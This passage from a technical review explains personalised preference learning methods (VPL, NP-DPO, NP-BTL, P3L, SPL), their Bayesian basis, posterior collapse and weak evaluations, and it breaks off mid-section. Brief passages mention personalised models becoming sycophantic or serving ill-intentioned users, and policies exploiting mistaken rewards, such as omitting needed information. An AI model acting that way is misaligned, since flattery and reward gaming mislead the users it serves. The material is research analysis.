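VPL trains one policy that takes z as an input, so adapting to a new user requires no further training. Poddar and colleagues start with recorded movements without rewards. For each recording, they draw a z from the prior (the distribution over user representations that the model assumes before seeing any comparisons) and use the decoder to label every state with the reward that a user with that z would give it. They then train the policy on the labelled recordings with Implicit Q-Learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no new interaction with the environment. For a new user, the encoder turns a few comparisons into z, which the policy uses to choose actions.

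The VPL paper tested the method on simulated users in several tasks. In the maze, users wanted a moving point to go to different places. In the box task, they wanted the robot arm to leave the box in one of two locations. A shared reward averaged the users' goals in the maze, so the policy trained on it went to the wrong place. In the box task, the shared-reward policy picked a location without regard to the user. VPL's policies had higher success rates in both tasks. In the maze, they did about as well as a policy with access to each user's true goal, and VPL had a similar advantage over a shared reward in a harder version with ten goals.

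The household tasks were closer to reranking. A robot had to put a bowl in the user's preferred place, or tidy kitchen objects by material or function. The robot already had routines for moving and placing things, so it only had to choose the option with the highest predicted reward, and the researchers didn't train a conditioned policy. In the bowl task, the shared reward learned to favour the desk, which most users preferred, while VPL usually found each user's preferred place. VPL kept a large advantage with 100 simulated users.

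These experiments measured how the policies behaved, which is a stronger test than predicting choices. But the users' goals were few and easy to tell apart, and each had a clear definition of success. Poddar and colleagues didn't train a conditioned language model.

Their recipe would also need a change to work with their UltraFeedback reward model. It draws z from the prior during training, which makes sense only if real users' representations resemble draws from the prior. The penalty that keeps them similar had a weight of up to 1 in the robot tasks but zero on UltraFeedback, so a language policy might be trained on values of z that the encoder never produces. Using the encoder's output for actual training users would avoid this.

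### NP-DPO

Kobalczyk and colleagues trained a conditioned language model with NP-DPO, a method that learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

DPO starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to increase a language model's reward while keeping it close to a reference model, normally a copy from before this training. Write π(A) for the trained model's probability of producing response A to a given prompt, π_ref(A) for the reference model's probability, and λ for the strength of the penalty on moving away. The best possible model satisfies

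π(A) = π_ref(A) · e^(r(A)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(A) = λ log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) + λ log Z.

Z is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. The remaining term, r̂(A) = λ log(π(A)/π_ref(A)), is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made response A more likely and negative if less likely. The DPO loss is −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)). In NP-DPO, π also depends on the user's context comparisons, but π_ref doesn't.

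Language models assign a tiny probability to any given long response, so logarithms are easier to work with. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −180 to −170 and lowers that of the rejected one from −200 to −210. With λ = 0.05, the value used in NP-DPO, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. They differ by 1, so the predicted probability of the user's choice is σ(1), or 0.73.

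Each training step samples one of the simulated helpfulness or honesty users. The model gets between zero and six context comparisons from that user and predicts eight or nine target comparisons (the paper gives both figures). During training the targets include the context comparisons, but the accuracy tests count only comparisons the model hasn't seen. The encoder has the same design as NP-BTL's, but the context and target sets are smaller because training a language model takes more memory.

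The next part of the network turns z into instructions for the language model, gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. Each of gemma-2b's layers contains an attention block, which combines information from different tokens. For the output o_m of the block in layer m, the network computes a scale and a shift from z and applies

o′_m = scale_m(z) · o_m + shift_m(z).

The language model's blocks are modulated feature by feature, as in the decoder above. For example, a scale of (1.5, 0, 1) and a shift of (0, 0, 0.2) turn a block's output of (2, −1, 0.5) into (3, 0, 0.7), which strengthens the first feature, removes the second and slightly raises the third. A scale of 1 and a shift of 0 for every feature leave the output unchanged.

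The modified model then computes the probabilities of the target responses, and the DPO loss updates the encoder, the linear maps from z to the scales and shifts, and gemma-2b itself through LoRA. After training, a user's scales and shifts stay the same for every prompt and token, so the system can store them and generate text as usual, with one extra multiplication and addition per feature in each block. A service could share one set of language-model weights among many users. Kobalczyk and colleagues call the modulation a prototype and suggest that other designs might need fewer parameters.

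### Why implicit-reward accuracy isn't enough

Kobalczyk and colleagues judged NP-DPO by how often it gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward. Ordinary DPO on the mixed data averaged 50%, as the shared reward had. NP-DPO became more accurate for both types as it received more context comparisons. The comparisons therefore changed the model's relative probabilities in the right direction, but nobody read text generated by the model, so the result doesn't show whether users would have preferred it.

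A model can rank a pair of responses correctly while becoming less likely to produce the chosen one, because the loss depends only on the gap between implicit rewards. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response falls from −180 to −185 and that of the rejected one falls from −200 to −215. The implicit rewards are −0.25 and −0.75, so the pair is scored as correct. But the model is now less likely to produce either response, and the lost probability has gone to other text that isn't included in the test.

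Even a change in the right direction may be far too small to affect what the model writes. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −250 to −245 and lowers that of the rejected one from −180 to −185. The implicit rewards favour the chosen response, but the model is still e⁶⁰ times as likely to produce the rejected one.

The test pairs also come from a fixed collection, and gemma-2b's own responses may differ considerably from them. Modulation could make the model's text repetitive or ungrammatical without changing which response in each stored pair scores higher. A direct test would be to generate answers to the same prompts with a helpfulness user's comparisons and then with an honesty user's, and have people or a separate model rate both sets for helpfulness and honesty. If the steering works, the first set should be rated more helpful and the second more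 honest.

An explicit reward model can mislead in a related way, because training a policy searches for responses with high rewards, including those rewarded by mistake. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites research on this problem and concludes that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that personal rewards may be especially vulnerable because they come from limited and sometimes narrow feedback. For instance, if someone's few comparisons all favour the shorter answer, a policy might learn to leave out necessary information. The concern is plausible, but neither paper establishes how much worse the problem is for personal rewards.

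### Testing what the steered model writes

The simplest way to use a conditional reward model is to generate several responses and return the one with the highest reward. This doesn't require changing the language model, and differences in reward scale between users don't matter. But the result can only be as good as the best candidate, so if every candidate is long, the user can't get a short answer.

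Reward-guided decoding has more influence because it adjusts token probabilities as the model generates text. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) calls balancing high reward with natural language a major challenge for these methods. Another difficulty is that a decoder like NP-BTL's learned from complete responses but would have to score unfinished ones.

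*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards and estimates it from ten of the user's responses. People preferred the resulting personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

That is direct evidence that people preferred the new answers, but weaker evidence that they preferred them because they were personalised, since optimising for a reward can also add qualities that nearly everyone likes. Having each person compare answers optimised for them with answers optimised for somebody else would separate the two explanations.

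*P-GenRM* (2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct with a reward model that takes a user's past comparisons as input. One version uses the reward model to supply preference pairs for DPO, and the other uses it to score responses for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 then give the same training signal as rewards of 100, 110, 120 and 130, so GRPO removes the differences in offset and size that VPL had to correct separately. But it also stretches almost equal rewards to the same spread as very different ones, which can turn noise into a strong signal.

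The researchers evaluated both versions by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how personalised the responses were, from 1 to 5. This tests generated text, which NP-DPO's evaluation didn't. But the raters are also language models and may share the reward model's mistakes about what a user wants.

*FSPO* (2025) describes a test with real users. Its language model, much like NP-DPO's, takes a few of a person's comparisons as input. Participants provided these by labelling a fixed set of response pairs, and the researchers then compared the model's answers to new questions with a baseline's. With simulated users, they averaged the results over several sets of comparisons per user. This wasn't feasible with people, so we can't tell from the human study how much the answers depend on which comparisons a person makes.

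Steering a language model towards a user's preferences could also lead to harmful responses. Poddar and colleagues warn that personalised models could become sycophantic or adapt to people with bad intentions, and suggest letting designers specify topics where the model shouldn't personalise. *One Adapts to Any* proposes combining the personal reward with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe responses. A user's comparisons could then change the style of an answer but not remove the limits that apply to everyone.

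## Training on many sampled users

An untrained encoder produces a z that gives the decoder no information about the user. The two networks learn together, over thousands of sampled users. For each user, the encoder computes z from a few of the user's comparisons, and the decoder uses z to predict some of the others.

### NP-BTL's training loop

Kobalczyk and colleagues train NP-BTL by repeating five steps:

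1. Pick a user at random.
2. Draw a set of context comparisons, C, and a set of target comparisons from that user's data.
3. Run the encoder on C to get z.
4. Score both responses in every target comparison with the decoder, and add up −log σ(r(chosen | C) − r(rejected | C)).
5. Adjust the weights of both networks slightly to lower this total.

The encoder improves only because a more informative z makes the targets easier to predict. The network never receives a label for the user's type. Suppose a user chose the brief answer in every context comparison, but the decoder scores a brief target answer 0.2 below a detailed one. If the user chose the brief answer here too, the loss is 0.80. Step 5 then adjusts the decoder to favour brevity more when given this z, and adjusts the encoder to produce a z with that effect from similar contexts.

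Each update uses a batch of 64 tasks, with one sampled user per task. All 64 tasks have the same number of context comparisons, chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 10, and each has 20 targets. Training on UltraFeedback lasts at most 450 updates, and the researchers keep the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. A full run makes 576,000 target predictions from 28,763 training pairs, so each pair serves as a target about 20 times on average.

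Simulated users make this reuse easy. For each task, the software picks helpfulness or honesty with equal probability, draws pairs from a shared pool and labels them by the chosen rule. It can therefore simulate any number of users, but there are only two kinds, and they never make labeling mistakes.

The 20 targets include the context comparisons, as in NP-DPO and as is usual for neural processes. A user with ten context comparisons therefore contributes only ten new targets, and on average a quarter of the targets are context comparisons. Including them may help the encoder learn to preserve the information in its input, but the model can also predict them correctly by copying, so the accuracy tests exclude them.

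### What different context sizes teach

The eleven context sizes are equally likely, so about 41 of the 450 updates have no context comparisons. In those updates the encoder gives every user the same z, so the decoder can do no better than predict what the population as a whole would choose. That prediction becomes the model's starting point for a new user, which Garnelo and colleagues describe in *Neural Processes* as a prior learned from data. The model's inferences from a few examples then serve as the prior when more arrive.

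The network learns how far to move from that starting point by training on sets of the other sizes. A single choice should change a prediction less than five choices that agree. A network trained only on sets of ten would never predict from one comparison during training, and might give one choice as much weight as ten.

### Why the loss leads to Bayesian prediction

The right amount to move is the amount that Bayes' rule gives, and the training loss is lowest when the model moves by exactly that much. Take one set of context comparisons C and a new pair, A and B. Many different users could have produced C. Let p be the proportion of their choices that would go to A, and let q be the probability that the model predicts. The average loss is

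L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and its slope is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p. This holds for every context and every pair, so the best possible network always predicts the true probability given C.

If users come in types, that probability is

p = Σₜ P(t | C) · P(A ≻ B | t).

P(t | C) is the posterior probability that the user belongs to type t given the comparisons C. It is proportional to the type's frequency multiplied by the probability that a user of that type would make those choices. The network doesn't have to calculate posteriors explicitly, because lowering the loss pushes its predictions towards those that the explicit calculation would give.

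Suppose half of users prefer brief answers, half prefer detailed ones, and everyone chooses against their preference 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 users, 450 who prefer brevity and 50 who prefer detail will choose the brief answer in a first comparison. The posterior probability that one of these 500 users prefers brevity is therefore 450/500, or 0.9. In a second comparison, 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50 will choose the brief answer again, so the correct predicted probability of that choice is 410/500, or 0.82.

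The prediction is lower than the posterior because even a user who likes brevity chooses the brief response only 90% of the time. A second brief choice raises the posterior to 0.99 and the prediction to 0.89, and further choices cannot raise the prediction above 0.9. After one brief and one detailed choice, the prediction is back at 0.5. The lowest possible average loss falls from 0.69 with no comparisons to 0.47 after one, and approaches 0.33 as the user's type becomes certain. Because comparisons make a lower loss possible, training teaches the encoder to use them.

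### What the derivation assumes

The argument assumes that the network has enough capacity to represent the right predictions and that training finds them. A larger network isn't always enough for NP-BTL, because the model gives each response one reward for each context, and averages over several user types sometimes don't fit any set of rewards. Suppose a user is equally likely to be one of three types, who rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B and never make mistakes. The user then prefers A to B with probability 2/3, B to C with probability 2/3, and C to A with probability 2/3. No three rewards can produce this cycle, but VPL could produce it by averaging predictions over several draws of z. The problem disappears once the comparisons identify the user's type, since each type has a consistent ranking.

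NP-BTL's synthetic experiment shows how close the trained model came to an exact Bayesian predictor. The two user groups disagree about half of all random pairs. These users make no mistakes, so one choice on such a pair identifies the group. The chance that n comparisons include no such pair is (1/2)ⁿ, and the best possible accuracy is then 75%. The exact Bayesian predictor would therefore have an accuracy of 1 − 0.25 × (1/2)ⁿ.

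| Context comparisons | NP-BTL's accuracy | Exact Bayesian accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 99.98% |

NP-BTL learned the population average almost perfectly but used the comparisons less efficiently than it could have. With five comparisons, its accuracy was close to the 93.75% that an exact predictor would reach with two. Training lasted at most 50 updates in this experiment, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

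The derivation also assumes enough training users. If the training data came from only 50 real people, the network with the lowest loss would treat those 50 as the whole population. It could match a new user to the training users who made similar choices and copy the rest of their preferences, even if the new user's other preferences were different. NP-BTL's simulations avoid this problem because every new user belongs to one of the two training types.

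New users must also come from the same population as the training users. Suppose the model in the brevity example trains on equal numbers of the two types, but 80% of new users prefer detail. After a user makes one brief choice, the correct probability that they choose the brief response in the next pair is 0.65, but the model predicts 0.82. Differences in how reliably people choose cause similar errors. A model trained on users who never make mistakes should become certain after one informative choice, so if a real person clicks the wrong response, it may confidently predict the wrong preference. NP-BTL's training on conflicting pairs from two types of user also doesn't determine what the model should predict for someone who chooses the more helpful response in one comparison and the more honest one in another.

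### VPL's evidence lower bound

VPL starts from a different calculation. Its decoder gives the probability of a choice for one particular z. The probability for a user about whom nothing is known is an average over all possible values of z, which is too expensive to compute exactly. Poddar and colleagues instead maximise an evidence lower bound, a quantity that is never greater than the log-probability they want:

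log P(choice) ≥ E[ log P(choice | z) ] − KL( q(z | C) ‖ p(z) ).

Here q(z | C) is the distribution the encoder produces from the context comparisons, and p(z) is the prior. The first term on the right is the average log-probability of the user's choice when z is drawn from q(z | C). Training estimates it by drawing a z, scoring both responses and applying the Bradley–Terry formula, so this part of the loss differs from NP-BTL's only in that z is random.

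The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. If the prior is a standard Gaussian and the encoder gives one coordinate of z a mean μ and a standard deviation s, that coordinate contributes

½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

The KL divergence is 0 when μ = 0 and s = 1, which is what the encoder would output if the comparisons gave no information about the user. It is about 1.00 when the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The bound therefore rises when z helps predict choices and falls as the encoder's output moves away from the prior. If the penalty outweighs the gain in prediction, the encoder may stop using the comparisons, a failure called posterior collapse.

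The original neural process offers a way to reduce this charge. Garnelo and colleagues first give a bound with a standard Gaussian prior, then a second one that they say better reflects how people use the model. The second bound concerns the targets given the context, and replaces the fixed prior with the encoder's own output for the context. The penalty becomes

KL( q(z | C and targets) ‖ q(z | C) ).

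During training, the encoder runs once on the context and once on the context and targets together. Suppose the context alone gives a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and adding the targets changes these to 1 and 0.4. The KL penalty between the two distributions is about 0.12, whereas the penalty for the second distribution against a standard Gaussian would be 1.00. The penalty reflects only what the targets add, so it shrinks as the context becomes more informative. With VPL's prior, the penalty usually grows, because more comparisons identify the user more precisely and move the distribution further from the prior.

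In the robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues let training adjust the prior's mean and variance, which improved performance and stability, but the prior was still the same for every user. On UltraFeedback, the penalty has zero weight, so only the first term of the loss remains. VPL's results there therefore don't depend on the choice of prior, and its loss differs from NP-BTL's mainly in the random draw of z.

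### Repeating targets with different contexts

Poddar and colleagues found that larger language datasets required making 4 or 8 copies of each target comparison, each with a different set of context comparisons from the same user. The UltraFeedback dataset with two user types has about 4,000 pairs labelled by each type, so eight copies give about 32,000 training examples per type.

If a target always appears with the same context, the network can learn the answer by memorising some detail of that context. When the same target appears with eight different contexts, the common feature is the user's preference, so the encoder is more likely to extract it. Poddar and colleagues call this augmentation essential for learning an effective encoder.

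Poddar and colleagues draw the contexts from a smaller subset of the data, with 100 comparisons for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2-7B. Even 16 comparisons give 12,870 possible sets of eight. The subset works like a fixed questionnaire from which each new user answers a few questions. Reusing the same comparisons makes the encoder's task easier, but the results don't show whether the encoder could use comparisons that arise naturally in conversation, which they leave for future work.

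NP-BTL gets a similar benefit without making copies, because it draws new context and target sets for every task. It also needs only one encoder run for all 20 of a user's targets, while VPL with eight copies would need 160.

### Training data must show who made each choice

Both methods need several comparisons from each annotator. At the published settings, NP-BTL needs 20, and VPL needs at least nine when it takes eight as input and predicts one. An anonymous code is enough to show which comparisons came from the same annotator. Poddar and colleagues consider this a small requirement because annotators often label comparisons in batches.

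The requirement follows from the Bayesian argument. If a context mixed comparisons from other users chosen at random, it would contain no information about the person who made the target choice. The model would then minimize its loss by ignoring the context and predicting the population average. Adding millions of unlinked comparisons would make that average more accurate but wouldn't teach the encoder how one person's choices relate to each other.

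*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) notes that annotators are usually anonymous and proposes recording how long each choice takes. It uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. With response times, the population's average preference can be estimated without identifying anyone or asking anyone twice. This improves a shared reward, but a system can't infer a particular user's preferences from an average.

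### P3L and anonymous training data

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to personalise rewards without annotator codes. Their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), finds a small set of directions along which behaviours differ, then uses a new user's comparisons to weight each direction, rather than training on users as tasks. They test it on simulated driving and robot tasks.

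P3L first turns each trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, into an embedding φ. A frozen network called MaskedDP processes the trajectory, and a small added module summarises its output. The anonymous version trains this module by hiding different parts of the same trajectory, then pulling the two resulting embeddings together and pushing the embedding of another trajectory away. A second version uses annotator codes to pull together the embeddings of trajectories that the same annotator preferred and push away the embedding of one that a different annotator preferred.

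For each comparison in the crowd data, P3L then subtracts the rejected trajectory's embedding from the chosen one's. It applies principal component analysis (PCA) to find the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. If some drivers like speed and others dislike it, the differences in speed might be +2 for one group and −2 for the other, so they vary a lot even if their average is zero. PCA can therefore find the speed direction without data on who made which choice. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite, because PCA doesn't show which of the two a user prefers.

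The crowd's choices have less influence on this step than the method's name suggests. Reversing a choice changes a difference from +2 to −2, but the square is 4 either way. Choices affect the variance only by changing the average difference, which is close to zero when opposing preferences balance. The anonymous version's encoder doesn't use choices either. P3L can therefore work without annotator codes partly because it learns mostly how the trajectories differ, and relies on the new user's comparisons to learn preferences.

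For a new user, P3L gives direction wᵢ the weight

kᵢ ∝ exp( average of log σ( wᵢ · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)) ) ),

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. A direction gets more weight if it predicts the user's choices well. The personal reward of a trajectory is (Σ kᵢwᵢ) · φ. If someone always picks the trajectory that is faster by 2 units, the "faster" direction gets a weight of 0.88 and the "slower" direction gets 0.12.

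These weights are the same after three such choices as after 300, because the formula uses an average. Bayes' rule would instead multiply the probabilities of the choices, giving "faster" a weight of over 0.99 after three. More comparisons make P3L's average more reliable but don't by themselves increase its confidence. The formula accepts any number of comparisons, which Kalra and colleagues present as an advantage over VPL, whose encoder they say needs a fixed number. That is true of the encoder they tested but not of VPL's language version.

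Each simulated user cares about one objective, such as speed in the driving task or opening the microwave in the kitchen task. The table gives the average accuracy on unseen comparisons.

| Task | New user's comparisons | Shared reward | VPL | P3L with annotator codes | Anonymous P3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 3 objectives | 30 | 70.2% | 66.7% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Reaching, 4 targets | 60 | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
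| Humanoid, 5 objectives | 250 | 76.3% | 74.9% | 88.3% | 77.9% |
| Kitchen, 2 jobs | 15 | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100.0% | 90.4% |
| Kitchen, 3 jobs | 90 | 53.2% | 51.4% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| Kitchen, 4 jobs | 180 | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |

Anonymous P3L beat the shared reward in every task, though only narrowly on the humanoid. VPL did no better than a shared reward, whereas it did much better in Poddar and colleagues' own robot experiments, so the result may be due more to VPL's settings than to the method. On the humanoid task, for example, Kalra and colleagues gave VPL's encoder one comparison at a time because training failed with larger sets. They call this failure posterior collapse, which means that z carries no information, but their appendix reports that the encoder returned undefined numbers, which is a different problem.

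The gap between the two versions of P3L is larger in the success of the trained policies than in prediction accuracy. With two kitchen jobs, P3L with annotator codes completed the user's preferred job 83% of the time. The anonymous version did so 33% of the time, slightly less than VPL's 36%, even though the anonymous version predicted 90% of comparisons correctly and VPL only half. With four jobs, the success rates were 66% with codes and 5% without. On the reaching task, both versions produced better policies than VPL or the shared reward. Annotator codes therefore seem to matter more for difficult behaviour than the prediction results suggest.

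Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on users unlike any in training by leaving out one kind of user at a time, then adapting to that user with 30 comparisons. On the reaching task, anonymous P3L predicted 94% of choices correctly and VPL 42%. In one case VPL got every choice wrong. The test sets were small, with 15 comparisons for reaching and 10 for driving. The Bayesian argument gives no guarantee for users from outside the training population, but P3L can still represent them if their preference lies along a direction in which the training trajectories differ.

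P3L also trained much faster than VPL. On the humanoid task, the anonymous version of P3L took 14 seconds, while VPL took about five hours. But P3L needs the number of PCA directions in advance, and Kalra and colleagues chose it by trying several values. New users provided 15 to 250 comparisons, while NP-BTL uses at most ten. All the users were simulated, and none of the tasks involved language. P3L builds on a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues that applied PCA to language-model embeddings, but that work focused on predicting preferences and didn't train personalised policies. In text, the directions with the most variation might reflect length or formatting, even if users disagree mainly about something else.

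## When the model ignores the comparisons

A model can fail to learn to use the comparisons even when using them would lower the training loss. In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution over z for every user, and the decoder scores responses from their text alone. The model then behaves like an ordinary shared reward model, whatever comparisons it receives. In VPL, this shared distribution is the prior, so the KL penalty falls to zero.

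Gihoon Kim and Euntai Kim reported the problem in March 2026 in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained VPL with Llama 3 models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. On Pets, where two types of simulated user disagree only about dogs and cats, the encoder they show put the types in separate clusters. On UltraFeedback comparisons from two or four types of user, the types merged into one cluster.

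In a collapsed run, the encoder's means and variances carried some information early in training, then drifted to those of the prior. Replacing the encoder's z with random noise barely changed the probability the decoder assigned to the user's choice.

### Why training gets stuck

Kim and Kim suggest two causes. The first is that noisy choices and widely varying texts make it hard for the encoder to compress the comparisons into a stable z, so the decoder learns to ignore z. The second is that the decoder also receives the full prompt and response, which may be enough to predict many choices.

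These causes can reinforce each other. If the decoder gives z almost no weight, changing z hardly affects the prediction loss, so the encoder gets almost no signal about how to improve. Even a weak penalty can then pull the encoder's output to the prior.

The penalty was very weak in these experiments. If each of z's 1,024 coordinates had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the total KL divergence would be about 1,020. The main setting multiplied this by 3 × 10⁻⁶, giving a penalty of 0.003. For a model equally confident in every prediction, raising accuracy from 57% to 61.6% would lower the prediction loss by about 0.017. A useful z would therefore have reduced the prediction loss by more than the penalty it added, so the collapse was probably a failure of training and not the solution that minimized the total loss.

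Kim and Kim measured collapse by counting active units, which are coordinates of z whose mean varies across the test data by more than a small threshold. On the two-type data, VPL with the 3B model had no active units at a penalty weight of 3 × 10⁻⁷, 88% at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 14% at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The collapse at the weakest penalty suggests that a strong penalty isn't the only cause. On the four-type data, VPL had no active units at any of these weights with either model.

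### The swap test

To find out what a working encoder does differently, Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons and ran the encoder on both versions. This swap test simulates a person who makes exactly the opposite choices. With the 3B model on Pets, the swap left the variance almost unchanged but reversed the sign of the mean, so a mean of (1, −2) would become (−1, 2). With the 8B model, neither changed, so the encoder's output didn't depend on which responses the user had chosen.

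The 8B model's collapse may have been partial. VPL with this model correctly predicted 75.3% of choices on Pets, compared with 60.7% for a shared reward. That gap would be surprising if z carried no information about the user in any run.

### Three changes to VPL

Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) trains the encoder to behave as the working one did. Let μ and ℓ be the mean and the logarithm of the variance for a user's comparisons, and μ′ and ℓ′ the same quantities after the swap. SPL adds a mirroring loss:

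L = ½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The first term is 0 when the swap reverses the mean and 1 when the mean keeps its direction. The second term is 0 when ℓ keeps its direction, and its weight η is set to 0.1.

The mirroring loss depends only on the direction of the means. Means of (0.01, 0.02) and (−0.01, −0.02) satisfy it as well as (1, 2) and (−1, −2) do, but random variation in z could easily hide the difference between the smaller pair. The loss alone therefore doesn't ensure that the encoder produces a signal the decoder can use.

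The next change is a normalizing flow, a series of reversible steps that turns the encoder's Gaussian into a more flexible distribution, possibly with several peaks. The encoder outputs an extra list of numbers, c, and a corresponding list c′ for the swapped comparisons. SPL splits these into

c_d = ½(c − c′) and c_s = ½(c + c′).

If c = (5, 2) and c′ = (5, −2), then c_d = (0, 2) and c_s = (5, 0). The swap reverses c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. Information that doesn't depend on who won each comparison, such as the topics of the prompts, cancels out of c_d. Each step of the flow then computes

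z_k = shift_k(z_{k−1}, c_d) + scale_k(z_{k−1}, c_s) · z_{k−1}.

SPL multiplies coordinate by coordinate and uses two steps. Only the swap-reversing signal enters the shift directly, and only the swap-invariant signal enters the scale. The final z isn't guaranteed to mirror exactly, because the shift and scale functions needn't be symmetric. Kim and Kim prove that the upper bound on the error is smaller than for an ordinary flow, but this doesn't prove that the error itself is always smaller.

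The last change is the adaptive decoder, the feature-wise modulation described earlier. It is meant to give z more influence when z is informative and less when it is uncertain.

### How much SPL helps

The table shows accuracy at a penalty weight of 3 × 10⁻⁶, with the percentage of active units in brackets. Kim and Kim don't report active units for Pets.

| Model and data | Shared reward | VPL | SPL |
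|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Pets | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| 3B, two types | 62.3% | 62.4% (88%) | 63.3% (93%) |
| 3B, four types | 57.1% | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (82%) |
| 8B, Pets | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100.0% |
| 8B, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% (91%) | 63.7% (97%) |
| 8B, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% (96%) |

SPL improved accuracy by about five points on the four-type data, where VPL had collapsed, but by only about one point on the two-type data. On the two-type data, VPL hadn't collapsed by the active-units measure, but it was still no better than a shared reward. Its z varied without improving the predictions, perhaps because it encoded the topics of the comparisons. A high count of active units therefore doesn't show that the model has learned users' preferences.

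The ablation, which removes parts of SPL in turn, used the four-type data and the 8B model.

| Parts of SPL | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring loss | 57.18% | 0% |
| Flow | 59.10% | 11% |
| Adaptive decoder | 56.95% | 0% |
| Mirroring loss and adaptive decoder | 56.87% | 0% |
| Mirroring loss and flow | 62.14% | 94% |
| Flow and adaptive decoder | 62.08% | 93% |
| All three | 62.21% | 96% |

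Every successful combination includes the flow. Replacing SPL's flow with an ordinary one lowered accuracy by about two points with either model, so separating the two signals inside the flow seems to matter. The benefit of the mirroring loss depends on the model. Removing it from the full method lowered accuracy by three points with the 3B model, even though 79% of the units stayed active, but by only 0.13 points with the other model.

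### Whether the opposite user exists

Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a user's choices is equivalent to changing the sign of their reward function, since both change the probability of choosing A over B from σ(r(A) − r(B)) to σ(r(B) − r(A)). If two types of users disagree on every pair, reversing one type's choices gives the other's. For example, if one response in every pair is more helpful and the other is more honest, reversing the choices of a user who prefers helpfulness gives those of a user who prefers honesty.

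The reversed user is less realistic when people share some preferences. Both types of user in Pets rank birds first and rabbits last, so neither would make the reversed choices on comparisons that include a bird or a rabbit. Reversing the preferences of someone who likes correct, brief answers would produce someone who likes wrong, long ones.

SPL doesn't require such people to exist, because it uses the swap only in the encoder and the flow and never trains the decoder to predict the swapped user's choices. A decoder could keep a shared reward for correctness and use z for length, so that if z represented a user who likes correct, short answers, −z would represent one who likes correct, long answers. However, the justification for the flow assumes that reversing z should reverse every choice probability, which would be wrong for this decoder. Mirroring is a useful constraint when z represents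 only differences between users, but it doesn't describe everything they want well.

### VPL's separated clusters

An experiment by Poddar and colleagues shows that VPL's decoder uses z. They reversed some of the answers in users' context comparisons at test time. VPL still beat the shared reward with 25% of the answers reversed and fell to the shared reward's level at 50%, when the answers carried no information about the user. A collapsed model would have performed the same however many answers were reversed. The separate clusters they plotted for the two UltraFeedback types don't by themselves show that the decoder uses z.

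Poddar and colleagues tested the original VPL under different conditions from Kim and Kim's. They removed pairs on which all users agreed, so a shared reward scored about 50% on the two-type data. It scored 62% on Kim and Kim's version, so the two types must have agreed on at least 24% of test pairs if they were equally common. When users agree more often, the decoder can predict more of their choices from the text alone, and the context is less informative. Poddar and colleagues also set the penalty weight to zero on UltraFeedback, a value Kim and Kim didn't include when they compared penalty weights.

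These differences can't fully explain the conflicting results. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran both methods using the original code and language models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. On their two-type data, VPL scored 50%. A shared reward also scored 50%, so agreement between users doesn't explain VPL's low score. SPL scored 52.7% with the smaller model and 50.6% with the larger. Across three datasets and both models, SPL beat VPL by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the largest gain varied considerably between runs.

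Wang and colleagues' method, which updates some of the model's weights, reached about 75%, so the four context comparisons contained enough information for a better result. Their training set had 7,516 examples, close to the number of distinct pairs in the original data, so they may have left out the repeated targets with different contexts that Poddar and colleagues considered essential. The rerun confirms that VPL can fail easily, but gives only weak support for SPL as a general remedy.

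### A remedy for federated training

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* reports collapse when each user's data stays on a separate device, called a client. With little data per client, the penalty can outweigh the gain in prediction. The proposed method replaces the standard prior with a weighted mixture of other clients' distributions:

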